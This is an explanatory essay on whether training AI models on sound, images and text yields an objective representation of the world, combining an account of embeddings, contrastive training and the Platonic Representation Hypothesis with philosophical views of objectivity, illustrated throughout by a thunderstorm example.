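# Can training on sound, images and text give an AI model an objective representation of the world?

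## What does training on sound, images and text produce?

Multimodal training means training one AI model, or several linked models, on more than one kind of data, or modality. Common modalities are text, images, video and sound. A decade ago, a typical model handled only one modality, in tasks such as translating sentences, sorting photographs or transcribing speech. Many large models in 2026 accept several, and some can answer a spoken question about a photograph.

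A model trained on sound, images and text turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Everything the model then does with the input depends on this list. Some researchers argue that as models get larger and better, their representations are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. This claim is called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, a model trained on enough sound, images and text might represent the world in a way that does not depend on any particular camera, language or place.

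### From a storm to a list of numbers

Three people record a thunderstorm over a small town at night. One photographs a bolt of lightning behind the church, another uses a phone to record the rain and a long roll of thunder, and the third writes, "Lightning lit up the church, and the thunder came nine seconds later." A computer already stores all three as numbers (colour values, air-pressure readings and character codes), but it is hard to tell from these raw numbers what the files have in common. Moving the camera slightly, for example, would change a great many pixel values even though the storm is the same.

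A model first cuts each file into pieces. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each. Pictures and sound need one more step, and Google's Gemma 4 12B uses about the simplest version of it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that the model divides a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 6,912 numbers per square. It divides sound into 40-millisecond slices of 640 readings each. Essentially one multiplication by a table of learned weights then turns each square or slice into a list as long as a token's. Five seconds of thunder become 125 lists. The model then processes all the lists in the same way. Successive layers adjust each list using the others, so the list for a white streak comes to reflect the dark sky around it. The other Gemma 4 models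 start with an encoder, a separate network that has already learned to process pictures or sound.

This leaves many lists per file, which some models built for search and comparison combine into one. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that averages the lists and converts the average into 768 numbers. These numbers define an arrow in a 768-dimensional space, and the model scales them so that the arrow has length one. The photograph, the recording and the sentence each become 768 numbers in the same space.

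None of the 768 numbers has a fixed meaning by itself; the important thing is how the lists compare. For arrows of length one, similarity is usually measured by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For example, a model that used only three numbers might give the photograph (0.8, 0.6, 0), the recording (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a picture of a birthday cake (0, 0, 1). The photograph and recording would then have a similarity of 0.96, and each would have a similarity of 0 to the cake. Swapping the first and third entries in every list would change all the lists but none of the similarities. Any rotation of the whole space would also preserve the similarities.

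*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) characterises a representation by the similarities it sets up between items. For example, one model might place a photograph of a storm closest to pictures of fireworks, which look similar, while another places it closest to flooded streets and fallen branches, which are related to the storm by something more like cause. By this measure the two models represent the storm differently, even if they assign very similar numbers to the storm itself.

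### How training arranges the lists

The arrangement is the work of training, and developers have three common ways of going about it, which they often mix.

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token. Given "after the flash they counted to nine and then heard the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights so that "thunder" gets a higher one next time. If a photograph comes before the sentence, the same procedure trains the model to use the picture to predict the words. But if the model predicts only words, training gives it no incentive to retain visual details that never help predict them. Some developers therefore train the model to predict pictures too. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained a single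 model from scratch on text, captioned images, raw video and video paired with actions. It predicted the next token for text, and for visual data it used flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into the missing image. However, the best-performing version was not built entirely from scratch, because it processed pictures with SigLIP 2, an existing image model trained to match pictures with text. Language therefore influenced its visual side from the start.

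Matching of that sort is contrastive training. It starts from pairs: the storm photograph with its own caption is a match, and the same photograph with a caption about a wedding is a mismatch. Training pulls the lists of matched items together and pushes those of mismatched items apart. Leaving out some refinements, the penalty that Schechter Vera and colleagues use for one matched pair is

penalty = −log [ e^(s/τ) / ( e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(s′/τ) ) ]

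where s is the similarity of the matched pair, each s′ is the similarity of a mismatched pair, Σ adds these up, and τ is a small number that sets how sharply differences count. Say τ is 0.1, and two wrong captions have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the photograph. If the right caption also stands at 0.3, the penalty is about 0.76. If training raises it to 0.8, the penalty drops below 0.01.

Developers often add wrong answers that are nearly right, such as a caption about fireworks over a church, because the model soon stops learning from easy mismatches. The choice of mismatches affects what the model represents. If no wrong caption differs from the right one only in the direction of the wind, this penalty does nothing to make the model represent the wind. Huh and colleagues similarly point out that the training of CLIP, a well-known model that learns from matched images and captions, targets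 only the information that vision and language share. If the photograph shows the colour of the church door but the caption doesn't mention it, matching the two doesn't train the model to represent that colour.

The remaining method is to join models that already exist. LLaVA, one of the examples Huh and colleagues discuss, feeds the output of a trained image model into a trained language model through a small two-layer network. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map (one multiplication by a table of weights), which was enough for captioning pictures and answering questions about them. These connections are surprisingly simple, and Huh and colleagues count that as one sign that the two models had developed similar representations independently.

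In practice, developers combine these methods. EmbeddingGemma 2 starts from the weights of a Gemma 4 language model, attaches Gemma 4's sound encoder without changing it, and trains on matched pairs. In its first, text-only stage, almost all of the training consists of reproducing the lists of numbers that a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, computes for the same inputs. If the two models place the storm near similar things, one reason is that the smaller model was trained to copy the larger one.

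### One model, or several compared

EmbeddingGemma 2 places the storm photograph and the storm sentence close together because its developers penalised it during training whenever it did not. Their closeness shows that the engineering worked, but it is not by itself evidence that the world itself causes pictures and words to be arranged in the same way.

A different kind of experiment takes models that had no training in common and compares them afterwards. Huh and colleagues did this with models trained only on images and models trained only on text. The lists themselves do not allow a direct comparison, since they can differ in length and their entries have no shared meaning, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods, using pictures from Wikipedia together with their captions. Imagine the thunderstorm in such a collection. The image model yields the ten pictures closest to the storm photograph,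 the language model yields the ten captions closest to the storm caption, and one counts how many of the ten items appear on both lists. Three in common make 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is one measure of what researchers call representational alignment, meaning how far two models treat the same inputs as similar. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values.)

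Researchers can compare models trained separately on images and text to test whether both kinds of data lead to the same arrangement of representations when training doesn't link them. They can use a jointly trained model to test whether sound or images change what it would have learned from text alone.

### What current models take in

It is hard to find out how much sound the leading models of 2026 have trained on. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output. Yet the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of this material entered the training as transcripts, captions or other text. A transcript of the storm recording might contain only the word "thunder" in brackets, in which case the model received a third person's words and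 no sound.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists text and images for Claude Opus 5 and marks audio and video "not applicable", although speech-to-text models supplied some of the synthetic data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a newer model, also mentions images and PDFs. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists all four as inputs. Google's training on audio and video also uses text. Its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that generates video with sound, reports that the audio and video data had written captions at several levels of detail. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Chinese model that takes in text, images and sound and can reply in speech. *Encoder-Free Multimodal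 LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video.

The European Union's AI Act requires the public summaries. They give sizes only in broad ranges, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies by the need to protect trade secrets. The top range for audio is a million hours or more. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. They had found 80 summaries, but none for another 46 models that they think need one. For usefulness, they gave the summary for Gemini 3 Pro a C and those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+. One summary from Pleias, a much smaller developer, got an A+. An outsider cannot work out from the OpenAI document how many thunderstorms are in the data or which towns they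 occurred over.

### Recordings as projections of one world

Huh and colleagues use a simple diagram to relate the photograph, the recording and the sentence. A camera produces an image, X, of the world, Z, and a description of the world in words is a text, Y. Both are projections of Z, much as a shadow is a projection of a solid body. The body determines its shadow, which leaves out most of the body. Their hypothesis is called "Platonic" after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows on a wall.

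Tong and colleagues use the same allegory differently. According to The Decoder, they regard text as a lossy compression of reality and suggest that language models have learned to describe the shadows without ever seeing the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues count all training data as shadows, including pictures. Theirs seems the safer use of the allegory, because a photograph depends on its lens, exposure time and camera position, just as a sentence depends on its writer. The other version makes it sound as if pictures would show a model the objects themselves. Huh and colleagues' version also allows one shadow to come from another. If a writer captions a photograph of a storm without having seen the storm, the caption is a shadow of a shadow and adds no independent observation.

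Each projection loses different information, so the thunder is missing from the photograph and the church is missing from the recording. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They call this an important limitation of their hypothesis, because two models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. More information can be lost when the input is prepared for the model. EmbeddingGemma 2 typically samples video at one frame a second, and a flash of lightning usually lasts less than that, so a film of the storm can reach the model without any lightning.

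The nine-second delay between lightning and thunder in the sentence also depends on where the listener was. Sound travels roughly 340 metres a second, so the writer stood about three kilometres from the strike, and somebody across town might have counted four seconds. A recording's viewpoint is whatever about the observer, instrument, language or place shapes it, apart from the thing recorded.

Combining recordings sometimes removes the viewpoint of whoever made them. If three people in different parts of a town time the gap between a lightning flash and its thunder, each can work out how far away the lightning struck. Only one point on the map fits all three distances, and that point doesn't depend on who was listening. The calculation works because the three people were in different places and their positions were known. Three people at the same window would all measure the same gap and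 learn only the distance from that window. Training data rarely include the position of every microphone, and nobody placed the microphones with such a calculation in mind. This leaves open whether a model that combines billions of photographs, recordings and sentences removes the viewpoint or only combines the viewpoints of those who happened to be recording.

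## What could "objective" mean when said of a learned representation?

Philosophers developed their accounts of objectivity for beliefs, theories and scientific methods, not for lists of numbers. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel applies the term primarily to beliefs and knowledge. A list of 768 numbers is not a belief, and it can't be true or false about the world until somebody supplies a rule for reading it, such as "inputs with similar lists show similar things" or "multiply the list by these weights to get the distance to the lightning". Calling a representation objective is therefore a claim about what people can read from it by such a rule, and about how it changes when the recording changes.

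### Faithfulness to the facts

On the simplest account, a claim is objective if it describes the facts correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* notes that "objective" is then a success word, so a claim that gets the facts wrong cannot be objective, however careful its author was. A representation is objective in this sense if what one reads from it is true. For example, if the rule for distances gives three kilometres for the storm recording, the lightning must actually have struck three kilometres from the phone.

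In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey distinguishes three uses of the word "objective". The world is objective because it is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks. A truth is objective because it depends on the world and not on who believes it. A method is objective if following it reliably leads to truth. Confusing these uses makes the case for objective AI look easier than it is. The world Z in Huh and colleagues' diagram can be objective even if a model's representation of it is not, just as a town can exist even if a map of it is wrong.

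A claim can be true and still depend on a viewpoint, as "the thunder came nine seconds later" does. The British philosopher Bernard Williams took a similar view of "grass is green", as his critic Hilary Putnam explains in his Gifford Lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. On Williams's view, people know that grass is green, but the word "green" groups things in a way that suits human eyes, and an investigator with different eyes might have no use for it.

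### Stepping back from a viewpoint

Nagel describes three steps by which people arrive at descriptions that depend less on a viewpoint. With thunder, the first step is to realise that the boom is the effect of something outside us acting on the ear. The second is to realise that this cause has other effects, such as rattling windows, and would have them even if nobody were listening, so it need not resemble the boom. The third is to try to describe the cause without mentioning how it seems to people or any other creature, which leads to pressure waves in the air. Someone who had never heard a sound could understand this description, given enough mathematics.

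In the new conception, the earlier view becomes one of the things to understand, and one can confirm or correct it. For example, a person who knows about pressure waves can explain why the same thunder cracked for one listener and rumbled for another. Nagel later called the end of this process "the view from nowhere". Axtell (2016), in *Objectivity and 'First Philosophies'*, warns against assuming that Nagel thought people could reach it, since Nagel kept stressing how paradoxical a goal it is for human beings.

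Nagel also thought the physical description was incomplete, because it begins with how things appear and then leaves appearances out. The way thunder sounds to a frightened child is also part of the world. He sought a conception of the world that includes points of view, with one's own as just one among many. Williams summarized the idea in *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review in the London Review of Books, where he said that an objective account of a point of view is not itself given from that point of view.

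Williams called the least perspectival description of the world the "absolute conception". In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he explains that any competent investigators might reach it, even if their senses and culture were quite unlike those of human beings. He claimed that some concepts depend less than others on their users' peculiarities, as "air pressure" depends less on human ears than "loud" does, but he agreed that a description without concepts was impossible. He also did not think the less perspectival description was better for every purpose. A family deciding whether to bring the dog indoors, for example, wants to know whether the thunder is loud.

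According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the absolute conception was also supposed to include and explain all the other ways of representing the world, and relate them to one another. Putnam illustrates this with two people on a hillside, Elmer at the top and Ermintrude below, who look tiny to each other. From their sizes and positions and the laws of optics, one can work out both views and see that they don't conflict.

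### What stays the same when the observer changes

A more mathematical tradition defines objectivity as invariance, or staying the same under a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Hermann Weyl* explains that Weyl, a mathematician, compared objects to points on a plane, observers to coordinate systems and appearances to coordinates. Two people who draw different grids on the same map will give a church different coordinates, but they will agree on how far it is from the station. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) quotes a sentence in which Weyl equates objectivity with "invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". An automorphism is a change that preserves all the relations in a structure, as turning a map preserves the distances on it.

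The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the idea in his book *Invariances*. In a review for The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn lists Nozick's three marks of an objective fact: people can access it in different ways (by sight and touch, say, or in different laboratories), they can agree about it, and it holds regardless of what anyone believes, hopes or measures. Nozick thought that invariance explained all three. One of his examples was the measurement of temperature.

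Suppose that the temperature rises from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius. The number has doubled, so somebody might say that it is now twice as hot. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 41 and 50, and 50 is only about 1.2 times 41. "Twice as hot" was a fact about the Celsius scale and not about the weather. The conversion formula explains why:

F = 1.8 × C + 32

The 32 shifts the zero point, and ratios depend on where zero is. Comparisons between differences do better. The rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 10 to 15, and in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 41, 50 and 59, both rises are 9 degrees. This works for any three temperatures, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the 32 and dividing one difference by another cancels the 1.8:

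(F₃ − F₂) / (F₂ − F₁) = (C₃ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Some statements about a model's numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, just as "twice as hot" depends on the choice of temperature scale. For example, the storm photograph's list begins with 0.8, but rotating the space can change that number. The photograph is also closer to the thunder recording than to the birthday cake, and this stays true under any rotation, so it is a better candidate for a fact about how the model represents them.

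Stretching the space in one direction can change which items are closest, so whether the similarities are invariant depends on which changes one allows. Debs and Redhead, in *Objectivity, invariance, and convention*, likewise treat invariance as always relative to specified transformations. They accept that scientific representations depend on conventional choices but argue that they can still be objective. Weyl saw a related difficulty. *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (2015) describes a lecture in which he insisted on separating the automorphisms of a mathematical theory from those of the physical world. Enlarging every figure in school geometry leaves all the theorems intact, but a raindrop the size of a house would not behave like a raindrop. When Huh and colleagues characterise a representation by its similarities, they in effect choose,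 reasonably, to treat a rotation as a change of notation and a stretch as a change in what the model represents.

McGinn agrees with Nozick about temperature scales but disagrees with him about most other points. Nozick wrote that a bottle's shape and colour do not change when somebody moves it. McGinn objects that this reasoning would make the bottle's position less objective than its colour, even though painting the bottle would change its colour and not its position. Nozick also appealed to relativity theory, in which observers in relative motion measure different lengths and durations but agree on a certain combination of the two. McGinn replies that a length can depend on the frame of reference without depending on anybody's mind.

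These objections seem right if objectivity is defined as invariance. They are weaker against the narrower requirement that a representation stay the same when only the observer changes. For example, a representation of a storm's position should change if the storm moves, but not if somebody moves only the microphone. Debs and Redhead also give the observer a special place. According to *Conventional and Objective Invariance* (Lutz and Hartmann, 2009), Debs and Redhead claim that "perspectival" symmetry is necessary and sufficient for objectivity, while symmetry in general is not even necessary.

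### Can anyone leave a viewpoint behind?

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what scientists observe depends partly on their assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two astronomers at sunset. Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun moved, sees it sink behind the horizon, while Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth turned, sees the horizon rise towards a stationary sun. If Kuhn is right, the two cannot settle their disagreement just by looking more carefully.

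A model has no theory of the heavens, but its developers make decisions before training that have a similar effect. They choose, for example, how finely to divide images, how many frames of video to keep and which wrong captions to use as negative examples. Developers have to make some decisions of this kind however much data they use.

Evidence also tends to fit more than one explanation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones's fingerprints on the murder weapon are consistent with Jones's innocence, because Jones might have used it as a kitchen knife. The nine-second gap before the thunder is consistent with a strike anywhere on a circle around the listener. Other recordings narrow this down, but only if they are of the same flash. If the resulting positions make no sense, the error could be in the timing, a microphone's position, or the assumption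 that everyone heard the same thunder.

Even measurement has this problem. Early thermometer makers needed to know how a liquid or gas expands as it warms, but to check that, they needed a thermometer they already knew to be right. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the encyclopedia follows, investigators reasoned that thermometers of a reliable type should at least agree with one another, and air thermometers agreed best. This gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature. Ronald Giere, a defender of perspectival realism, concluded more generally that instruments too give only a perspective on the world, because every reading is a product of both the environment and the instrument.

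Realists have several replies. Sankey argues that it would be a miracle if a theory satisfied many of the standards of good science to a high degree and were still completely mistaken. He thinks the best explanation of the standards' success is that they lead to truth. *Facts and objectivity in science* distinguishes brute facts, such as the explosion of a distant star, from scientific facts, which people establish with telescopes and theories. It gives up the idea that science reports brute facts from no perspective, but keeps the weaker idea that science can be faithful to scientific facts. Williams points out a gap in the argument from perspective: the fact that all our concepts are human does not show that they are all equally local, or that nobody could tell from the inside that the concepts of physics are less local than those of politics.

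Williams's reply is the most useful one for judging models because it requires only that one representation can depend less on a viewpoint than another, not that anyone has reached the view from nowhere. People can test this by moving a microphone and checking how much a model's representation changes. Sankey's argument is harder to apply to models because it relies on a long record of successful theories, and a model that has learned to match captions to photographs has succeeded at something much narrower.

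### Procedures and communities

Some accounts of objectivity concern how people work more than what they find. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe "mechanical objectivity", the ideal of making scientific images by a fixed routine instead of the maker's judgement. Theodore Porter, another historian, traces the appeal of such routines to distrust, because officials whose judgement the public doubts can point to a calculation that anyone could repeat.

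A model computes its numbers mechanically. Nobody chooses the 768 numbers for the storm photograph by hand, and the model applies the same weights to every picture. A mechanical process can still be inaccurate, as when a thermometer with a misprinted scale gives everyone the same wrong reading. The human discretion that Daston and Galison's ideal is meant to exclude comes earlier, when developers decide which recordings to collect, which to throw out and what to count as a match. One can sensibly ask whether they followed a stated rule.

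The philosopher of science Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities. In her account, a way of inquiring is objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism", which has four conditions: places for people to criticise one another, such as peer review; shared standards; criticism that eventually changes what the community does; and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. These conditions don't apply to a learned representation, which is a list of numbers, but a company that publishes what its model trained on and changes the data when outsiders find something wrong could meet them. The public training summaries meet the first condition only in part, because they leave out much of what a critic would need to know.

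Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway go further than Longino. Haraway uses the phrase "situated knowledge" to say that all human knowledge comes from a particular perspective. Both hold that this can be an advantage, particularly for people with little power, who may notice things that others miss. Harding's "strong objectivity" requires researchers to investigate themselves, their communities and their practices as rigorously as they investigate their subject. For a model, this would mean studying who made the recordings, who wrote the captions and who decided what to leave out.

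Critics have questioned whether class, race and gender matter much to theories in physics. Their objection is fairly strong when applied to how pressure waves travel through air, but much weaker when applied to which towns' storms were recorded. According to the encyclopedia, feminist philosophers have also criticised drug trials with only male participants. The results of such a trial could be reported correctly, be the same whoever ran it, and be replicated by another laboratory on other men, but they still wouldn't show how the drug affects women.

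### Four tests

The accounts that bear on a representation itself, together with what the drug trials show about data, yield four tests:

- Accuracy: what one reads from the representation is true of the things in the recordings.
- Invariance: the representation of a thing stays the same when only the viewpoint changes.
- Independent agreement: models that learned from different data, and not from each other, arrive at the same representation.
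- Even coverage: the training data do not neglect some places, people, events or properties in favour of others.

A learned representation could be called objective because it is accurate, meaning faithful to the facts, or because it is invariant, a sense that comes from Nagel, Weyl and Nozick. A third sense is independent agreement, which Nozick includes among the marks of objectivity. Williams also expected investigators of different kinds to converge on the absolute conception. Cottingham, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, traces that expectation to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who described truth as the opinion that human inquiry tends towards in the long run.

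No single test of objectivity is enough. Imagine a model that gives every input the same numbers, say (1, 0, 0). Its representation is perfectly invariant, since moving the camera, changing the microphone or translating the caption makes no difference, but it contains no information about the input. Every pair of inputs, including the storm and the birthday cake, has a similarity of 1. If a second laboratory built an equally empty model from entirely different data, the two models would agree on every similarity. They could even get a perfect mutual nearest-neighbour score, because all the items would be tied for closest, and if both laboratories broke ties by the same file order, they would pick the same ten neighbours every time. The training data could also be perfectly even. Only accuracy rules this model out, because no rule could recover the distance of the lightning from numbers that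 are the same for a cake.

Accuracy is not enough to make a representation objective either. A model that only copies its input is accurate, since anything one could correctly work out from the storm photograph can also be worked out from the copy. But the copy changes whenever the camera does, because every pixel still depends on the viewpoint as well as on the storm.

Models can also agree because they learned the same mistake. If two sets of captions come from people who believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the models trained on them may both represent a second strike on the same church as unlikely. Good data aren't enough either, because a badly designed training procedure can learn nothing from an excellent sample of the world.

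Whether coverage is even also depends on the unit used. An equal number of recordings per person would include almost none from a desert, while an equal number per square kilometre would include almost none from a city. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that science aims only at truths worth pursuing, because there are far too many others, such as the total number of offside positions in a minor football league. Deciding which truths are worth pursuing takes a value judgement, and so does deciding what training data ought to cover. Measurement can't replace that judgement.

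The tests can also conflict. Kuhn noticed this about the standards that scientists share, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity. One theory may be more accurate while its rival covers more. In training, the most likely conflict is between invariance and accuracy. Suppose developers want all recordings of the same thunder to get the same list, so they train the model to ignore loudness. The lists then depend less on where the microphone was, but the model also discards a clue to how far away the lightning struck.

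### The viewpoint as one more fact

That conflict arises because the developers tried to remove the viewpoint by deleting its effects. Williams's account suggests that it would be better to describe the viewpoints too, as an objective description must if it has to explain how the partial views arise.

In the storm, one listener counted nine seconds between flash and thunder, and another, across town, counted four. A model that represents only "a storm over the town" treats the two recordings alike, but nobody could work out from its representation why the counts differ. Averaging them is worse, because six and a half seconds is wrong for both listeners. Now suppose that one part of the list gives the position of the strike and another part gives the position of the listener. The delay follows from the two together:

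delay = distance from strike to listener / speed of sound

A listener 3,060 metres from the strike should count nine seconds, and one 1,360 metres away should count four. The part of the list that describes the strike is the same for both recordings, as the invariance test requires, while the part that describes the listener changes because the listeners were in different places. This is a numerical version of Nagel's stepping back, because the description now accounts for each listener's view. A representation can also pass the invariance test without losing anything, because the test applies only to the part about the storm.

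Putnam doubted that Williams's absolute conception could account for meaning using only the basic quantities of physics. Physicists might predict every sound a speaker makes, he argued, without explaining how those sounds describe anything. His *Reply to Bernard Williams Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* argues that if it is a fact that John, from a certain perspective, referred to some object, then the absolute conception must somehow include that whole fact, including the perspective. Williams had already retreated somewhat in his 1978 book on Descartes, which called a unified, self-vindicating science of man and nature a "positivist fantasy". He later answered that an account of meaning might not belong to the absolute conception, and that leaving it out would not make the conception impossible.

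The dispute matters more for text than for pictures or sound. The viewpoint of a camera or a microphone consists largely of physical quantities, which the laws of optics and acoustics connect to the recording. A model could in principle represent those quantities alongside the scene. The viewpoint of the sentence "Lightning lit up the church" includes where the writer stood, why the writer mentioned the church and not the supermarket next to it, and what English speakers count as lighting something up. A model can represent the writer and the language as further facts about the sentence, but no formula like the one for the delay can derive the words from the storm and the writer.

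## Why might models of images, sound and text arrive at the same representation?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models become more alike as they improve and that what they share reflects reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept the first claim but reject the second. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, compare it to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

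"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" identifies three pressures in training that should leave models with little choice of representation, and derives mathematically which representation they would arrive at in a simplified world.

### Three pressures in training

A model that only has to separate daytime photographs from night-time ones could use the average brightness, the colour of the sky or the number of lit windows. If it must also name the weather, find a church and judge its distance, average brightness is no longer enough. Huh and colleagues argue that as developers add tasks and data, fewer representations work for all of them. This is hard to dispute, because any representation that works for ten tasks also works for any five of them. Ordinary training already covers many tasks, since a model that predicts the next word of internet text has to continue weather reports, recipes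 and court judgments. But the few representations that work for all these tasks can still be very different from one another, so adding tasks does not by itself guarantee that models arrive at the same one.

Models may also become more alike as they get larger. This argument assumes that one representation is best for all the usual training goals. Small networks may be unable to compute it, so networks of different designs learn different approximations. Similarly, two people who must each draw a coastline with ten straight lines will probably choose different lines, but with ten thousand lines each, both drawings will look like the coast. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to compute the best representation.

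Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which might make them less alike. Huh and colleagues respond that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and that this tendency should get stronger with size. Developers often encourage it with weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, but it also appears without such measures.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that a much simpler kind of network, the deep linear network, does converge, though for a different reason. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights. In the proof, two such networks learn the same task from different views of the same data, where each view is a reversible transformation of the same numbers. Countless settings of the weights solve the task equally well. For example, one layer could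 multiply the first number in its output by ten, and the next layer could divide it by ten again. The network's final output would be the same, but the stretch would change which inputs are closest to one another between those two layers. Two networks that both solve the task perfectly could therefore differ in which inputs they represent as similar, and most pairs of perfect solutions do.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang approximate its effect as a slight bias toward solutions at which single examples cause only small adjustments. The solutions that best fit this bias all have the same similarities between examples, apart from an overall scale, in every layer of both networks. This agreement doesn't depend on capacity or the number of tasks, because all the solutions being compared compute the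 same function. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues count as a source of simplicity, destroys the perfect agreement in this model.

The proof shows that two networks can agree because of a quirk of the training method, even when other solutions would have been just as accurate. It does not refute the three pressures, because real models are not linear. Huh and colleagues also mention a social cause. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware, so models could become similar for reasons that have little to do with the world.

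### From events to similarities

To find out what models might converge to, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world as a sequence of separate events that follow an unknown probability distribution. A recording always represents the same event with the same symbol and never uses that symbol for a different event. A camera would therefore have to record thunder, perhaps as a trembling windowpane, and a microphone would have to record lightning, perhaps as a click of static.

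The next step is to count which events occur close together. One chooses a window of time, say ten seconds, and looks at pairs of moments no further apart than that. Suppose that lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.2, and that a pair consists of lightning and thunder with a probability of 0.08. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. They occur together twice as often as chance would produce, and the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of that ratio:

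PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

PMI(lightning, thunder) = ln (0.08 / 0.04) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Unrelated events have a PMI of 0, and events that seldom occur together have a negative one.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of recordings and judges whether they come from nearby moments or from moments picked at random. Suppose it receives 10,000 pairs of each kind, and lightning and thunder make up about 800 of the nearby pairs but only about 400 of the random ones. For lightning and thunder, its best estimate is then odds of two to one that the moments were close together. The logarithm of these odds is ln 2, the same as the PMI. If the developers had used three random pairs for every nearby one, the odds would be two to three and their logarithm about −0.41. The logarithm would fall by the same amount, ln 3, for every other pair, so the order of the similarities would not change.

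The learner has no table of odds to consult. It computes a list of numbers for each recording and bases its judgement on the similarity of the two lists, known as their inner product. Training therefore pushes the lists towards an arrangement in which

inner product of the lists for a and b ≈ PMI(a, b) + a constant

This result is older than the hypothesis. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) credits it to a 2018 paper by van den Oord and colleagues. The penalty that trains EmbeddingGemma 2 has the same form, except that it divides each similarity by τ, so when τ is 0.1, a PMI of 0.69 corresponds to about 0.07 of similarity.

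Changing the names of events does not change how often they happen. If a written log uses "flash" only for lightning and "boom" only for thunder, then "flash" and "boom" also occur together with a probability of 0.08, and their PMI is also 0.69. The same is true of the white streak and the trembling windowpane in the pictures, and of the click and the rumble in the sound. Three models, each trained on one of these recordings, would therefore learn the same similarities without sharing any data. The argument doesn't depend on the type of recording, so it would also apply to touch, or to a kind of sensor that nobody has built yet.

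However, not every table of PMI values can be reproduced exactly as inner products between lists of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable lists exist if the probabilities vary smoothly enough. They call this condition somewhat strict, but they don't think convergence needs an exact match. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also treats PMI as the ideal target, and treats the length of the lists as a limit on how closely a model can approximate it. Two models with short lists could approximate the same PMI values in different ways.

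The derivation also compares nearby moments within one kind of recording, whereas models such as CLIP learn from images paired with captions. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) extends the PMI argument to such models. It assumes that every image in the domain has a nonzero chance of appearing with every caption. It needs further assumptions to show that a linear map connects two models' lists, more to show that the map preserves distances, and still more to show that the models classify things alike.

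### When a recording loses information

Real recordings are not one-to-one. Suppose that a lorry drives past as often as thunder sounds, with a probability of 0.2, and has nothing to do with the lightning. If thunder and the lorry sound the same on a cheap microphone, the recording contains only "rumble", with a probability of 0.4. Lightning occurs near a rumble with a probability of 0.08 + 0.04, or 0.12, and chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The PMI is now

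PMI(lightning, rumble) = ln (0.12 / 0.08) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A model trained on one-to-one pictures would learn 0.69 for lightning and thunder and 0 for lightning and the lorry, while a model trained on the sound would learn 0.41 for both pairs. More data would not change the 0.41, because it is the correct figure for what the microphone recorded.

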